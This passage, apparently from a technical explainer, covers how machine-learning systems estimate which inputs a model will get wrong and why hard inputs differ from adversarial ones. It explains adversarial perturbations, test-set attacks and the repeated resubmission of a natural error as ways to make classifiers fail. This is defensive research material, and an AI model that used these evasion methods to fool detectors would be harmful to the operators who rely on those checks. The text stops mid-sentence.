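# Difficulty detection in machine learning: separating hard inputs from adversarial inputs

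## What are hard inputs, adversarial inputs and detectors?

Difficulty detection means estimating, for each input to a machine-learning model, how likely the model is to get that input wrong. A program that names the animal in a photograph may do very well on pandas in daylight but badly on pandas in fog. An operator who can tell which photographs are likely to go wrong can send them to a person. Engineers apply the same idea to medical diagnosis and to self-driving cars, where a high estimated chance of error may switch off the autopilot.

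Some failures are caused by attackers, who alter images, emails and programs so that a model will misclassify them. Operators would like an alarm for these attacks too. The same difficulty estimate might flag both hard inputs and attacks, because it should rise where the model is likely to fail, and an attack aims to make the model fail. How well this works is mostly an empirical question, but answering it requires clear definitions of a hard input, an attack and a detection, and the literature uses some of these terms loosely.

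### Classifiers and their errors

Most of the research concerns classifiers, which predict which of a fixed set of categories an input belongs to. A standard test case is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A neural network trained on the training images takes a new image and returns ten positive numbers that sum to 1, one for each digit. It computes them from ten raw scores z₀, …, z₉ with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and predicts the digit with the largest pᵢ.

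These numbers are unreliable as probabilities because the exponential can turn a small gain in one raw score into a large gain in its share. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to an MNIST network and got an average probability of 91% for the predicted digit. When their network misclassified a real test digit, the probability of the wrong digit still averaged 86%.

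The largest probability is more useful for comparing images. Correct predictions tend to have even higher values than wrong ones, so ranking images by this value helps separate the two, even when the values are misleading as probabilities. A simple detector scores each image as 1 minus its largest probability and flags every image whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. Other scores can be used instead if they tend to rise with the chance of error. Any such score is called a difficulty signal.

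An error is a prediction that differs from the right answer. Researchers usually have to check predictions against a label that someone attached to the image, and that label can be wrong.

### A scrawled digit and an altered one

Suppose an MNIST network misclassifies two images. The first is a hastily written 7 whose top stroke is so short and slanted that it could be a 1. The network gives 0.50 to "1" and 0.46 to "7" (the figures are invented). The second image started as a neat 7, but someone who wanted the network to fail changed many of its pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. People still see a 7, but the network returns "1".

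The scrawl and the altered 7 are both hard inputs, since a hard input is one on which a given model is likely to err, whatever the reason. Only the altered 7 involves an attacker. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018), the source of the scrawl example, points out that such images are "clearly not adversarial" and yet would set off an automatic detector based on how spread out the predicted probabilities are. The operator should respond to a scrawl by getting a second opinion or asking the writer, but to an altered 7 by finding out who sent it and what else they have sent.

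### Inputs that are hard without an attacker

The scrawl is an ambiguous input, meaning that even an expert could defend more than one label for it. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines this formally. Let P(c | x) be the probability that input x belongs to class c under the true relation between inputs and labels, regardless of any model's prediction. Then x is truly ambiguous if and only if P(c | x) > 0 for more than one class c. P(1 | x) and P(7 | x) might both be about a half for the scrawl, while for the neat 7, P(7 | x) is 1 and the rest are 0. Taken literally, the definition includes inputs with only a one-in-a-million chance of a second label, and in practice researchers have to rely on human judgement.

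Ambiguity is easy to confuse with closeness to a decision boundary, but only the second depends on the model. A digit classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each digit, and the boundary between the "1" and "7" regions is where the two probabilities are equal. Predictions near that boundary are uncertain. Retraining the network on other data moves the boundary, but an illegible scrawl stays just as illegible. Weiss and colleagues note that where a boundary lies outside the ambiguous zone, the images between the boundary and the zone are clear, yet the model gets them wrong.

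They also offer some evidence that a network can be uncertain about an image that is not ambiguous. From the 10,000 MNIST test images, they took the 300 with the highest predictive entropy, a measure of how spread out the network's predicted probabilities are, and picked by eye the 18 that seemed most ambiguous. Only a few of the 18 clearly were. Of the other 282, some were invalid inputs, for which no label is right, and others were ordinary legible digits on which the network failed to favour a single answer. The selection was subjective, as they acknowledge, but 282 out of 300 is a large majority. Other datasets may contain more ambiguity than MNIST does.

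An out-of-distribution input is of a kind poorly represented in the training data. If hardly anyone in the training set puts a bar through their sevens, the network may misclassify a barred 7 that many readers would recognize easily. Weiss and colleagues distinguish out-of-distribution inputs from ambiguous ones using the example of a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If a patient has an implant of a sort that rarely appears in the training images, the image is out of distribution, and a doctor can label it correctly and add it to the training data. If the image does not contain enough information for anyone to decide, it is ambiguous, and more training data will not help. The best output is then a probability that reflects this uncertainty. If somebody uploads a picture that is not an ultrasound, the system should give no diagnosis.

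A mislabelled input can make a correct prediction count as an error, as when a network correctly reads a 7 that is labelled "1". In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to find labels in ten widely used test sets that a model's predictions made doubtful. Five crowd workers then checked each doubtful label, or a sample of them for the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong when fewer than three of the five agreed with it. By that standard, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. The validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had 2,916 wrong labels out of 50,000, or about 6%. MNIST had only 15 out of 10,000, but that is a significant number when compared with the roughly 169 test images that Hendrycks and Gimpel's network got wrong.

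These kinds overlap in practice. In 597 of the ImageNet cases, most workers judged that both the given label and the algorithm's alternative applied to the picture, so the given label was more incomplete than wrong. The workers also confirmed many of the labels that the algorithm had flagged, including that of an aeroplane seen from an unusual viewpoint, the pilot's seat.

Wrong labels that arise by mistake are called label noise. A poisoned example is a training example that someone planted or altered to change what the model learns. A clear image of a 7 labeled "1" could be label noise or a poisoned example.

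### Two meanings of "adversarial"

The altered 7 is adversarial in the narrow sense, which for image networks goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They found that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They computed the change by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described adversarial examples as dataset examples with small, intentionally worst-case changes that make the model answer wrongly with high confidence.

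In symbols, if the model f correctly classifies an image x as c, an adversarial example is an image x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x̃) ≠ c. The norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the change, for instance as the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is small enough that the correct label for x̃ is still c. This definition is still in use; *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with essentially the same one.

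*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) drops the limit on pixel changes, so an attacker may recolour a wall in the background, but it still requires that people give the image the same label before and after the change. The original image must also have exactly one correct label, and the model must get it right. Otherwise an attacker could claim success by leaving a misclassified image untouched, or by pushing the model from one valid label to another. By this standard, the scrawl cannot be the starting point of an attack. *SCOOTER* also requires that people not notice the modification, and in trials with 346 participants, all six attacks tested failed to meet this requirement.

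In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) define an adversarial example more broadly, as any input that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The input must come from an adversary. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that small changes have much to do with real security. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to get past a copyright filter, because viewers want the stream and will tolerate the changes.

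Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) designed a similar contest in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Attackers could submit any image, including one found by trial and error, as long as the human judges all agreed that it showed a bird or all agreed that it showed a bicycle. This rule excluded ambiguous images. The model had to answer correctly or abstain, and it lost if it made one confident mistake.

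An alarm has to handle whatever method an attacker uses, so the broader definition of an adversarial input suits it better: one that someone chose or altered to make the model fail. Under this definition, the pixels alone can't show whether an image is adversarial. If a fraudster writes fifty sevens, tries each on the network, and submits one that it misreads, that image is adversarial, even though it might be identical to a seven that an honest writer scrawled in a hurry.

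### Scoring a detector

An error detector flags inputs on which the model is probably wrong, while an attack detector flags inputs that probably come from an attacker. Both can use the same score and threshold, but we evaluate the resulting flags differently for each task. In a hypothetical example, a network receives 10,000 digits, an attacker has altered 50 of them, and a detector flags 300.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
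|---|---|---|
| Misread, no attacker | 130 | 30 |
| Misread, attacker altered it | 20 | 20 |
| Read correctly, no attacker | 145 | 9,645 |
| Read correctly, attacker altered it | 5 | 5 |

Three ratios summarise such a table. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of positives (the inputs the detector is meant to find) that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of all other inputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are positives.

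This detector does fairly well at finding errors. It flagged 150 of the 200 digits that the network misread, a true-positive rate of 75%, and 150 of the 9,800 that the network read correctly, a false-positive rate of 1.5%. Since 150 of its 300 flags were real errors, its precision is 50%. As an attack detector, it flagged 25 of the 50 altered digits (50%) and 275 of the 9,950 others (2.8%). Its precision falls to 8%, in part because attacks are rarer than errors.

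The bottom row of the table holds failed attacks. An error detector has no reason to flag them, but an operator looking for attackers would want to know about them. Failed attacks can be common. In Smith and Gal's tests on photographs of cats and dogs, one standard attack changed the label only about half the time.

Plain accuracy would be a poor measure here, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right on 98% of the digits as an error detector and 99.5% as an attack detector. All three ratios depend on the threshold, so researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

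Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.97 for the softmax score at detecting errors on MNIST. The area under the precision-recall curve, which roughly averages precision over thresholds, was only 48%, compared with 1.7% for guessing. It is much lower than the AUROC because precision, unlike AUROC, depends on how rare the errors are.

An AUROC also depends on which negatives the tester includes. If the harmless images in a test are all neat digits, a detector that mistakes scrawls for attacks will still look excellent. Such a scrawl is a hard negative, meaning a harmless input that the detector easily mistakes for an attack. Smith and Gal suspect that earlier work on predictive entropy missed these false alarms because its test cases were too limited.

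A detector that catches errors well may not catch attacks well. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated error detection and attack detection as separate tasks and left adversarial examples to another paper. Weiss and colleagues compared 16 error detectors, which they call supervisors, and found that those best at detecting true ambiguity did worse on adversarial, out-of-distribution and invalid inputs, and vice versa.

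*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a commercial detector of phishing webpages that sends the samples it is unsure about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such samples, researchers identified 100 adversarial ones, made with fairly simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. Flagging uncertain samples therefore did find real attacks, but with a precision of about 2%. The true-positive rate can't be calculated from these counts because they exclude any phishing page that the model confidently classified as harmless.

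## How can a system tell that a model is likely to err?

The simplest difficulty signals need only the probabilities p₁, …, p_C that a classifier with C classes already outputs. Others compare several models or measure properties of the network's activations, which are the numbers its units compute while producing an answer. Another approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors.

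### Signals from one prediction

Hendrycks and Gimpel's score, 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ, uses only the top probability. The margin is the gap between the two leading classes, p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎, and a small margin suggests a hard input. Some researchers use the gap between the raw scores instead, z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎, which under the softmax function equals ln(p₍₁₎ / p₍₂₎). Predictive entropy takes all the classes into account:

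H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

It is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and log₂ C bits when every class has an equal share.

The model gave the scrawled digit a probability of 0.50 for "1" and 0.46 for "7". If the other eight digits share the remaining 0.04 equally, its difficulty score is 0.50, its margin is 0.04 and its entropy is 1.32 bits, out of a maximum of 3.32. A neat 7 with a probability of 0.991 for "7" and 0.001 for each other digit has a difficulty score of 0.009, a margin of 0.99 and an entropy of 0.10 bits.

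The three signals can rank inputs differently when there are more than two classes. The predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same top probability, but the first is harder by margin (0 against 0.25) and the second is harder by entropy (1.5 bits against 1). Such cases seem to matter little in practice. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of a ten-class image classifier, ranked the test images by top probability and by entropy and found a rank correlation that rounds to 1.000.

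That classifier's errors were concentrated in a few animal classes. It labelled 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs, while the next most common confusion, cats labelled as birds, occurred 28 times. It recognised 97.1% of the automobiles but only 83.7% of the cats. It was also overconfident, with an average top probability of 0.981 on 1,000 images but an accuracy of only 92.4%.

### Splitting confusion in two

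An even split between "1" and "7" may mean that the digit is illegible, or that the network learned too little about digits of that kind. One prediction can't distinguish these cases, but several models might. An ensemble is a set of models that someone trained for the same task, for example from different random starting points. If member t outputs the probabilities pₜ, the ensemble's prediction is the average p̄ = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ, and its entropy splits into two parts:

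H(p̄) = (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ) + I

The first part is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions. The second, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model. It measures how much learning the true label would reduce our uncertainty about which model is right, and it is large when the members make confident predictions that conflict.

Suppose that two ensemble members classify two inputs, and only two classes are possible.

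| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Predictive entropy | Mean entropy of members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Second input | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

The ensemble's average prediction is the same for both inputs, so any signal computed from the average alone will be the same too. For the first input, both members assign the classes equal probability, as we would expect for an ambiguous input. For the second, each member assigns nearly all the probability to a different class. The training data evidently did not determine which class is correct, as we would expect for an unfamiliar input.

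Researchers call the two parts of a model's uncertainty aleatoric and epistemic. Malinin and Gales call them data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*. For example, a model that predicts fair coin flips has only data uncertainty.

Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so Smith and Gal use dropout, which sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero. They run the same image through one network T times, with different units switched off each time, and treat the runs as ensemble members. They also explain why a cruder measure, the variance of the members' probabilities, often works about as well as mutual information. Up to a constant factor, the variance is the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information. In the example above, the variance is 0 for the first input and 0.24 for the second.

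Neither part can be negative, so 0 ≤ I ≤ H(p̄). Mutual information is therefore low whenever the average prediction is confident, even if an attack has made that prediction wrong.

Malinin and Gales tested whether mutual information picks out unfamiliar images. They trained an ensemble of five networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and mixed its test images with images from three other collections. Mutual information separated the two groups with an AUROC between 0.895 and 0.932. Their own method, a prior network, is a single network that imitates an ensemble by outputting a distribution over probability vectors. It reached 0.957 to 0.982, helped by extra out-of-distribution images during training. However, when they trained it on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it barely separated CIFAR-10 photographs from CIFAR-100 ones (0.578, against 0.765 for the ensemble).

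The split is only as good as the ensemble. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, start from the quantity that one would ideally measure, the cross-entropy between the model's prediction p and the true probabilities p\*:

CE(p, p\*) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ p\*)

The KL divergence in the second term is zero when p and p\* match and grows as they differ. Nobody knows p\*, so every practical measure replaces it with a substitute, such as the ensemble's average. Schweighofer and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that the members' mean entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the input's true ambiguity. Two networks trained on very few barred 7s might both output (0.5, 0.5) for one, and the formula would then classify a legible digit as ambiguous. In Schweighofer and colleagues' experiments, how clearly the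 measures differed from one another depended heavily on whether the new data resembled the training data.

### Distance from the training data

The random-noise test on MNIST showed that a network can be confident about an input unlike anything in its training set. Let φ(x) be the vector of activations just before the final layer, which computes the raw scores as z = Wφ(x) + b. If an odd input doubles the length of φ(x), then, ignoring b, the gaps between the raw scores also double and the top probability moves towards 1. This can happen even if no training image has activations near φ(x). In *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, Yousefzadeh (2023) tries to map regions like this, where the model is bound to be confident without relevant training data.

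A natural remedy is to measure how far φ(x) lies from the activations of the training images. The k-nearest-neighbour distance is ‖φ(x) − φ(x₍ₖ₎)‖, where x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training image. The Mahalanobis distance measures from the centre μ_c of each class instead:

d_c(x)² = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how the activations usually vary, so the distance gives less weight to deviations in directions where large ones are common. The score is the distance to the nearest class. Prediction depth is the layer at which the network's answer settles, found by repeating a neighbour comparison at every layer. Researchers mostly use it to study training data.

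Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, get both kinds of confusion out of a single network's activations. For each class c they find the distance r_c from the input to its k-th nearest training example of that class, with k set to a fixed share η of the class. They estimate how densely the class occupies that neighbourhood as f(x | c) = η / (V r_c^d), where d is the number of activations and V is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. Bayes' rule turns these densities into class probabilities P(c | x). If ĉ is the predicted class and c\* its strongest rival, then

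ambiguity = P(c\* | x) / P(ĉ | x)

atypicality = 1 / f(x | ĉ)

An input halfway between two well-populated classes has high ambiguity, and an input far from all the training data has high atypicality. The second input can still have low ambiguity if the other classes are even farther away than the predicted class. Li and colleagues take the logarithm of each score, rescale it to run from 0 to 1 over the whole test set, and use a weighted average of the two.

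### Reconstruction, repeated tests and trained predictors

Reconstruction error measures the difference between an input x and the version x̂ that a network produces by compressing x and rebuilding it. The score is ‖x − x̂‖². A network trained only on digits should rebuild digits well and photographs of cats badly.

Hendrycks and Gimpel added a decoder to a classifier to reconstruct its input. They then trained a small scoring network to tell clean examples from distorted ones, using the classifier's activations and the squared differences between the input and its reconstruction. For telling MNIST digits from other images, the average AUROC rose from 0.93 with the classifier's top probability to 1.00 (rounded) with the scoring network. For telling clean speech from speech with background noise or in Chinese, it rose from 0.80 to 0.97.

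They did not test whether reconstruction finds misclassified inputs, and one of their results suggests it might not. The module detected distorted speech almost perfectly, although the distortion barely raised the speech network's error rate, from 29.69% of frames (short slices of sound) on the ordinary test set to 30.43%.

A system can also alter the input slightly and check whether the prediction stays the same. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) apply six mild changes to each image, including a small rotation, a blur and JPEG compression. Their score averages two quantities: the share of altered copies that keep the original label, and 1 minus the mean change in the top probability.

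They also prove a result that casts doubt on the approach. Let γ be the gap between the top two raw scores, and let Δ be the vector of changes that an alteration makes to the raw scores. To overturn the label, the winner's fall and a rival's rise must together make up the gap. The sum of two entries of a vector is at most √2 times the vector's length, so a flip requires

γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

An image with an unstable label therefore tends to have a small margin, which can be measured without altering the image. The repeated tests add information only if errors have unusually large Δ for their margin. Kalita and Singh found almost no such effect on unaltered data. Among images with similar margins, the size of Δ predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515.

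A trained failure predictor learns from examples that the classifier got right or wrong. It can be very small. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) combines two signals with a logistic formula:

s = σ(β₀ + β₁m + β₂g), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here s is the confidence score, m is the absolute margin, and g is the disagreement between predictions on altered copies of the X-ray. Both m and g are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The weights β are fitted to cases with known outcomes. A developer can test whether another signal helps by adding it to the formula and checking whether the AUROC rises. Larger error predictors use the network's activations directly. Both kinds of predictor need errors to learn from, and a classifier that fits its training set almost perfectly makes few errors on it, so the developer may have to set aside other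 labelled data.

### How well the signals find ordinary errors

The top probability was a strong early baseline for detecting errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, where the network got about a fifth of the images wrong. On text, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 for judging whether a film review was favourable to 0.96 for tagging parts of speech in newspaper articles.

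Many rival scores followed, but they came from separate research fields that tested them in different ways. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) complained about this in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* and compared the scores themselves. Later researchers cite their comparison as evidence that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt (2022) found that no score consistently outperformed the softmax baseline on medical images. A score that was better at detecting out-of-distribution images was not necessarily better at detecting errors.

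This is still roughly true in 2026. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) compared 19 existing scores and one of their own on networks that classify ImageNet photographs. The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors, averaged over 77 test sets of corrupted or otherwise unusual images.

| Signal | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
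| Largest raw score | 0.802 | 0.808 | 0.785 |
| k-nearest-neighbour distance | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| TrustScore (distance to predicted class against distance to others) | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| CANARY (Shin and Kim's method) | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

On the first network, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing. It did much better on the other two, so an operator can't assume that a distance score that works on one network will work on another.

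Shin and Kim argue that a distance score mostly measures how well the activations separate the classes, which the top probability already reflects. An experiment by Yousefzadeh fits this explanation. He assigned each CIFAR-10 image to the class with the closest training activations and got 94.40% right, compared with 94.37% for the network's own output.

CANARY tries to keep only the part of a model's activations that the top probability doesn't reflect. It removes the 512 directions in which the activations of correctly classified training images vary most. It then measures the distance from the input's remaining activations to those of the 100th-nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class. It converts this distance and the top probability to percentiles and combines the logarithms of the percentiles, with a weight of 0.70 to 0.95 on the top probability.

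The improvement is consistent but small. CANARY matched or beat the top probability's AUROC in 379 of 385 comparisons, but on the three networks above it gained less than 0.01. The practical difference is easier to see in the AUGRC, which *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) recommends. The AUGRC is the share of all inputs that a system both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over the possible cut-offs. CANARY lowered it from 155.3 to 153.3 per thousand for EfficientNet-B4, and from 98.2 to 98.0 for ViT-B/16. Shin and Kim also acknowledge that CANARY can't detect an error if the image's activations are typical of the wrong class.

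Other recent comparisons have also favoured the top probability. In *ShiftGuard*, distance was a weaker signal than confidence, and adding it to confidence and entropy made error detection worse. That was a single run with one way of combining the signals, so it doesn't contradict Shin and Kim's small gains. Kalita and Singh's consistency score did worse than the top probability on unaltered images in every family of models. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. But consistency helped on some noisy images and on attacked ones, where the confidence was misleading.

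Software testers use the same signals for test-input prioritisation. They may have thousands of unlabelled inputs and money to label only some, so they want an order that puts the model's errors first. The usual measure is the average percentage of faults detected:

APFD = 1 − (F₁ + … + F_M) / (NM) + 1 / (2N)

N is the number of inputs, M is the number of errors, and Fᵢ is the position of the i-th error in the list. A random order scores about 50%. A perfect order scores 1 − M/(2N), so the maximum score depends on the error rate.

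Li and colleagues compared their combination of ambiguity and atypicality with 22 other methods on six datasets, each in a clean, a corrupted and an attacked version. On the clean CIFAR-10 test set, where the network was 80.3% accurate, the highest possible score was 90.2%. Entropy scored 77.8%, the margin 77.2% and the new method 78.8%. At that error rate, these scores correspond to AUROCs of about 0.85, 0.84 and 0.86. The gain was larger on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, where entropy scored 83.9% and the new method 87.5%.

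Over all 18 tests, the new method had an average rank of 1.2. Entropy, the margin and one method designed to find failures tied for second at 5.8, while the other methods designed to find failures averaged between 7.9 and 10.7. Methods that order inputs by how many of the network's internal states they activate did worst, and one of them scored 31.9% on clean Fashion-MNIST, well below a random order.

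Li and colleagues' results suggest that distance can add more than Shin and Kim found, at least on some datasets. The two studies used different networks and test images, and each team tested a method it had invented. Unlike Shin and Kim, Li and colleagues rescale each score over the whole test set, which works for a tester with a full batch but not for an alarm that has to score inputs as they arrive.

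### Difficulty signals in language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It outputs a probability for each possible next token, but these probabilities don't directly give the probability that the answer is right, because the same correct answer can be worded in many ways and the model may write a long chain of reasoning before answering.

One alternative is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. Researchers give the model questions with known answers, record the activations h at a chosen layer and token, and mark each answer right or wrong. They then fit a formula such as

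P(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

The vector w defines a direction in activation space, and a question's score depends on how far its activations h lie along that direction. If h comes from the last token of the question, the system can compute the score before the model starts to answer, in time to send the question to a stronger model or a person.

Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained such probes on trivia questions, using open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and they did better than the confidence the models stated in words. When a model answered "I don't know", the probe's score tended to be low. The probes worked less well on some other tasks, and *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) interprets the results as a sign that mathematical reasoning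 makes success harder to predict with a linear probe.

Probes can also predict whether code written by a model will work. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last token of the task description predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests, with an AUROC of 0.881. Longer tasks tend to be harder, so part of this result could have come from the length of the description. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, and its linear effect was subtracted from the activations before the probe was fitted. Other visible features, such as a task's subject or wording, could also be clues to its difficulty.

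*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes a stricter comparison. It studies models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly, and it uses the activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Among 412 responses that had not stated an answer by then, a probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Only 45 of those answers were wrong, so the true figure could easily be several hundredths higher or lower. Across different questions, a probe on surface features did about as well as one on the activations, but the activations carried some extra information for comparing two answers to the same question.

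If a reader with no access to the model can predict its errors from the questions' text nearly as well as a probe of its activations can, the probe may mostly be detecting that some questions are hard. That is enough for deciding which questions the model should not answer, but the probe's accuracy is then weak evidence that the activations contain a separate estimate of the model's own reliability.

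Long reasoning makes early prediction harder. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at its highest reasoning setting. The probes used the activations before the response to predict whether the majority of five sampled answers would be right. A linear probe reached an AUROC of only 0.64. A small neural network with 256 hidden units reached 0.76, so the activations contained some information that the linear probe could not use. With ordinary answering, the neural network had little or no advantage over the linear probe.

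Probes need access to the activations, which users of a commercial model usually don't have, but they can ask the model how confident it is. Stated confidence may be well calibrated, meaning that answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time, or it may only rank the answers well, meaning that it is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For example, if a model solves one problem in ten and states 90% for that one and 80% for the rest, its ranking is perfect but its percentages are far too high.

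*ConfidenceBench* (2026) scores stated confidence on multiple-choice questions with the Brier score, the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and two models scored lower than the human tester. More reasoning and larger models generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newer models, was underconfident on all four types of question.

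On much harder problems, the percentages can be badly wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) collected 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, removed 13 after an audit, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to resolve the rest. They compared its stated chances of success with the results. The model was highly overconfident, but its stated chances still ranked the conjectures better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.714. A mathematician could use the stated chances to decide which conjecture to try first, but not to estimate how many the model would resolve.

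## Why is a hard input not thereby adversarial?

All these signals estimate how likely a particular model is to err. That depends on both the input and the model, so the same input can be hard for one model and easy for another. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to write sentences that a language model would misjudge. Given a short passage and a sentence, the model had to decide whether the sentence was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The first test set contains 1,000 sentences that one model, BERT, got wrong, so BERT's score on it is 0%. RoBERTa, a stronger model with the same training data, scored 47.6% on the same sentences. Another RoBERTa, whose training data included more examples of this kind, scored 73.8%.

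Whether an input is adversarial, in Gilmer and colleagues' broad sense, depends on who supplied it and why, and retraining the model cannot change that. An input can therefore be hard without being adversarial, and vice versa. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to read handwritten amounts on cheques.

| | Honest sender | Malicious sender |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for the network | A customer writes a neat 7, and the network reads it as 7. | A thief writes a neat 7 on a stolen cheque, and the network reads it as 7. |
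| Hard for the network | A customer scrawls a 7, and the network reads it as 1. | A fraudster alters a 1 so that people still see a 1 but the network reads it as 7. |

A difficulty signal is meant to distinguish hard inputs from easy ones. It can help an attack detector distinguish malicious inputs from honest ones only if the malicious inputs are harder, which has to be tested by experiment.

The thief's cheque is malicious but not adversarial in the strict sense, because the thief wants the network to read the amount correctly. An adversarial input can also be easy, as when the fraudster's alteration fails and the network still confidently reads 1.

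### The same image from two senders

A fraudster who tried out fifty handwritten sevens could submit the same image as an honest writer. A detector that receives only the image will flag both submissions or neither, so it will be wrong about one of them. Adding randomness to the detector doesn't help, because both submissions would still have the same chance of being flagged.

Attackers may well submit natural images. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits an ordinary, unaltered image and hopes that the model will misclassify it. All the defences in their survey are vulnerable to this attack, since all of them leave some errors on ordinary test images. Many of the defences increase these errors, which makes the attack easier.

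Gilmer and colleagues also found people with no knowledge of machine learning fooling a real system. Not Hotdog is a phone app that judges whether a photograph shows a hot dog, and users had posted its mistakes on Twitter. Some were elaborate jokes, such as a dachshund in a hot dog costume, but others were ordinary photographs of, for example, a granola bar or a traffic cone.

One natural error can do a lot of damage if the attacker can reuse it. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, considers a classifier with an error rate of r on ordinary images. An attacker who submits such images at random needs 1/r tries on average to find a mistake, and can then submit the same image again and again. Over m submissions, the error rate becomes

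r̃ = 1 − 1/(rm)

If the ordinary error rate r is above zero, the error rate under attack, r̃, approaches 100% as the number of submissions m grows. With r at 2% and m at 10,000, an attacker needs about 50 tries to find an error and can then resubmit it, so the classifier gets about 99.5% of the submissions wrong. Keeping r̃ down to 5% would require an ordinary error rate of about 1 in 10,000. Gilmer and colleagues recommend reducing ordinary errors, but Goodfellow, one of those colleagues, disagrees that this is a defence.

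This attack requires a chance to search. An attacker who tries on one pair of patterned glasses after another in front of a guarded face-recognition camera is likely to get arrested, but one who uploads fake photographs from anonymous accounts can try as many as they like. An attacker who buys a copy of the system can search in private, and the operator may then receive only one image, which could be a photograph that an honest stranger took for other reasons.

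### A limit on every detector that uses only the input

Attackers and honest users usually submit somewhat different inputs, and the size of the difference limits how well any detector can separate them. Let P₁ be the distribution of attackers' inputs and P₀ the distribution of honest users' inputs. The total variation distance between them is

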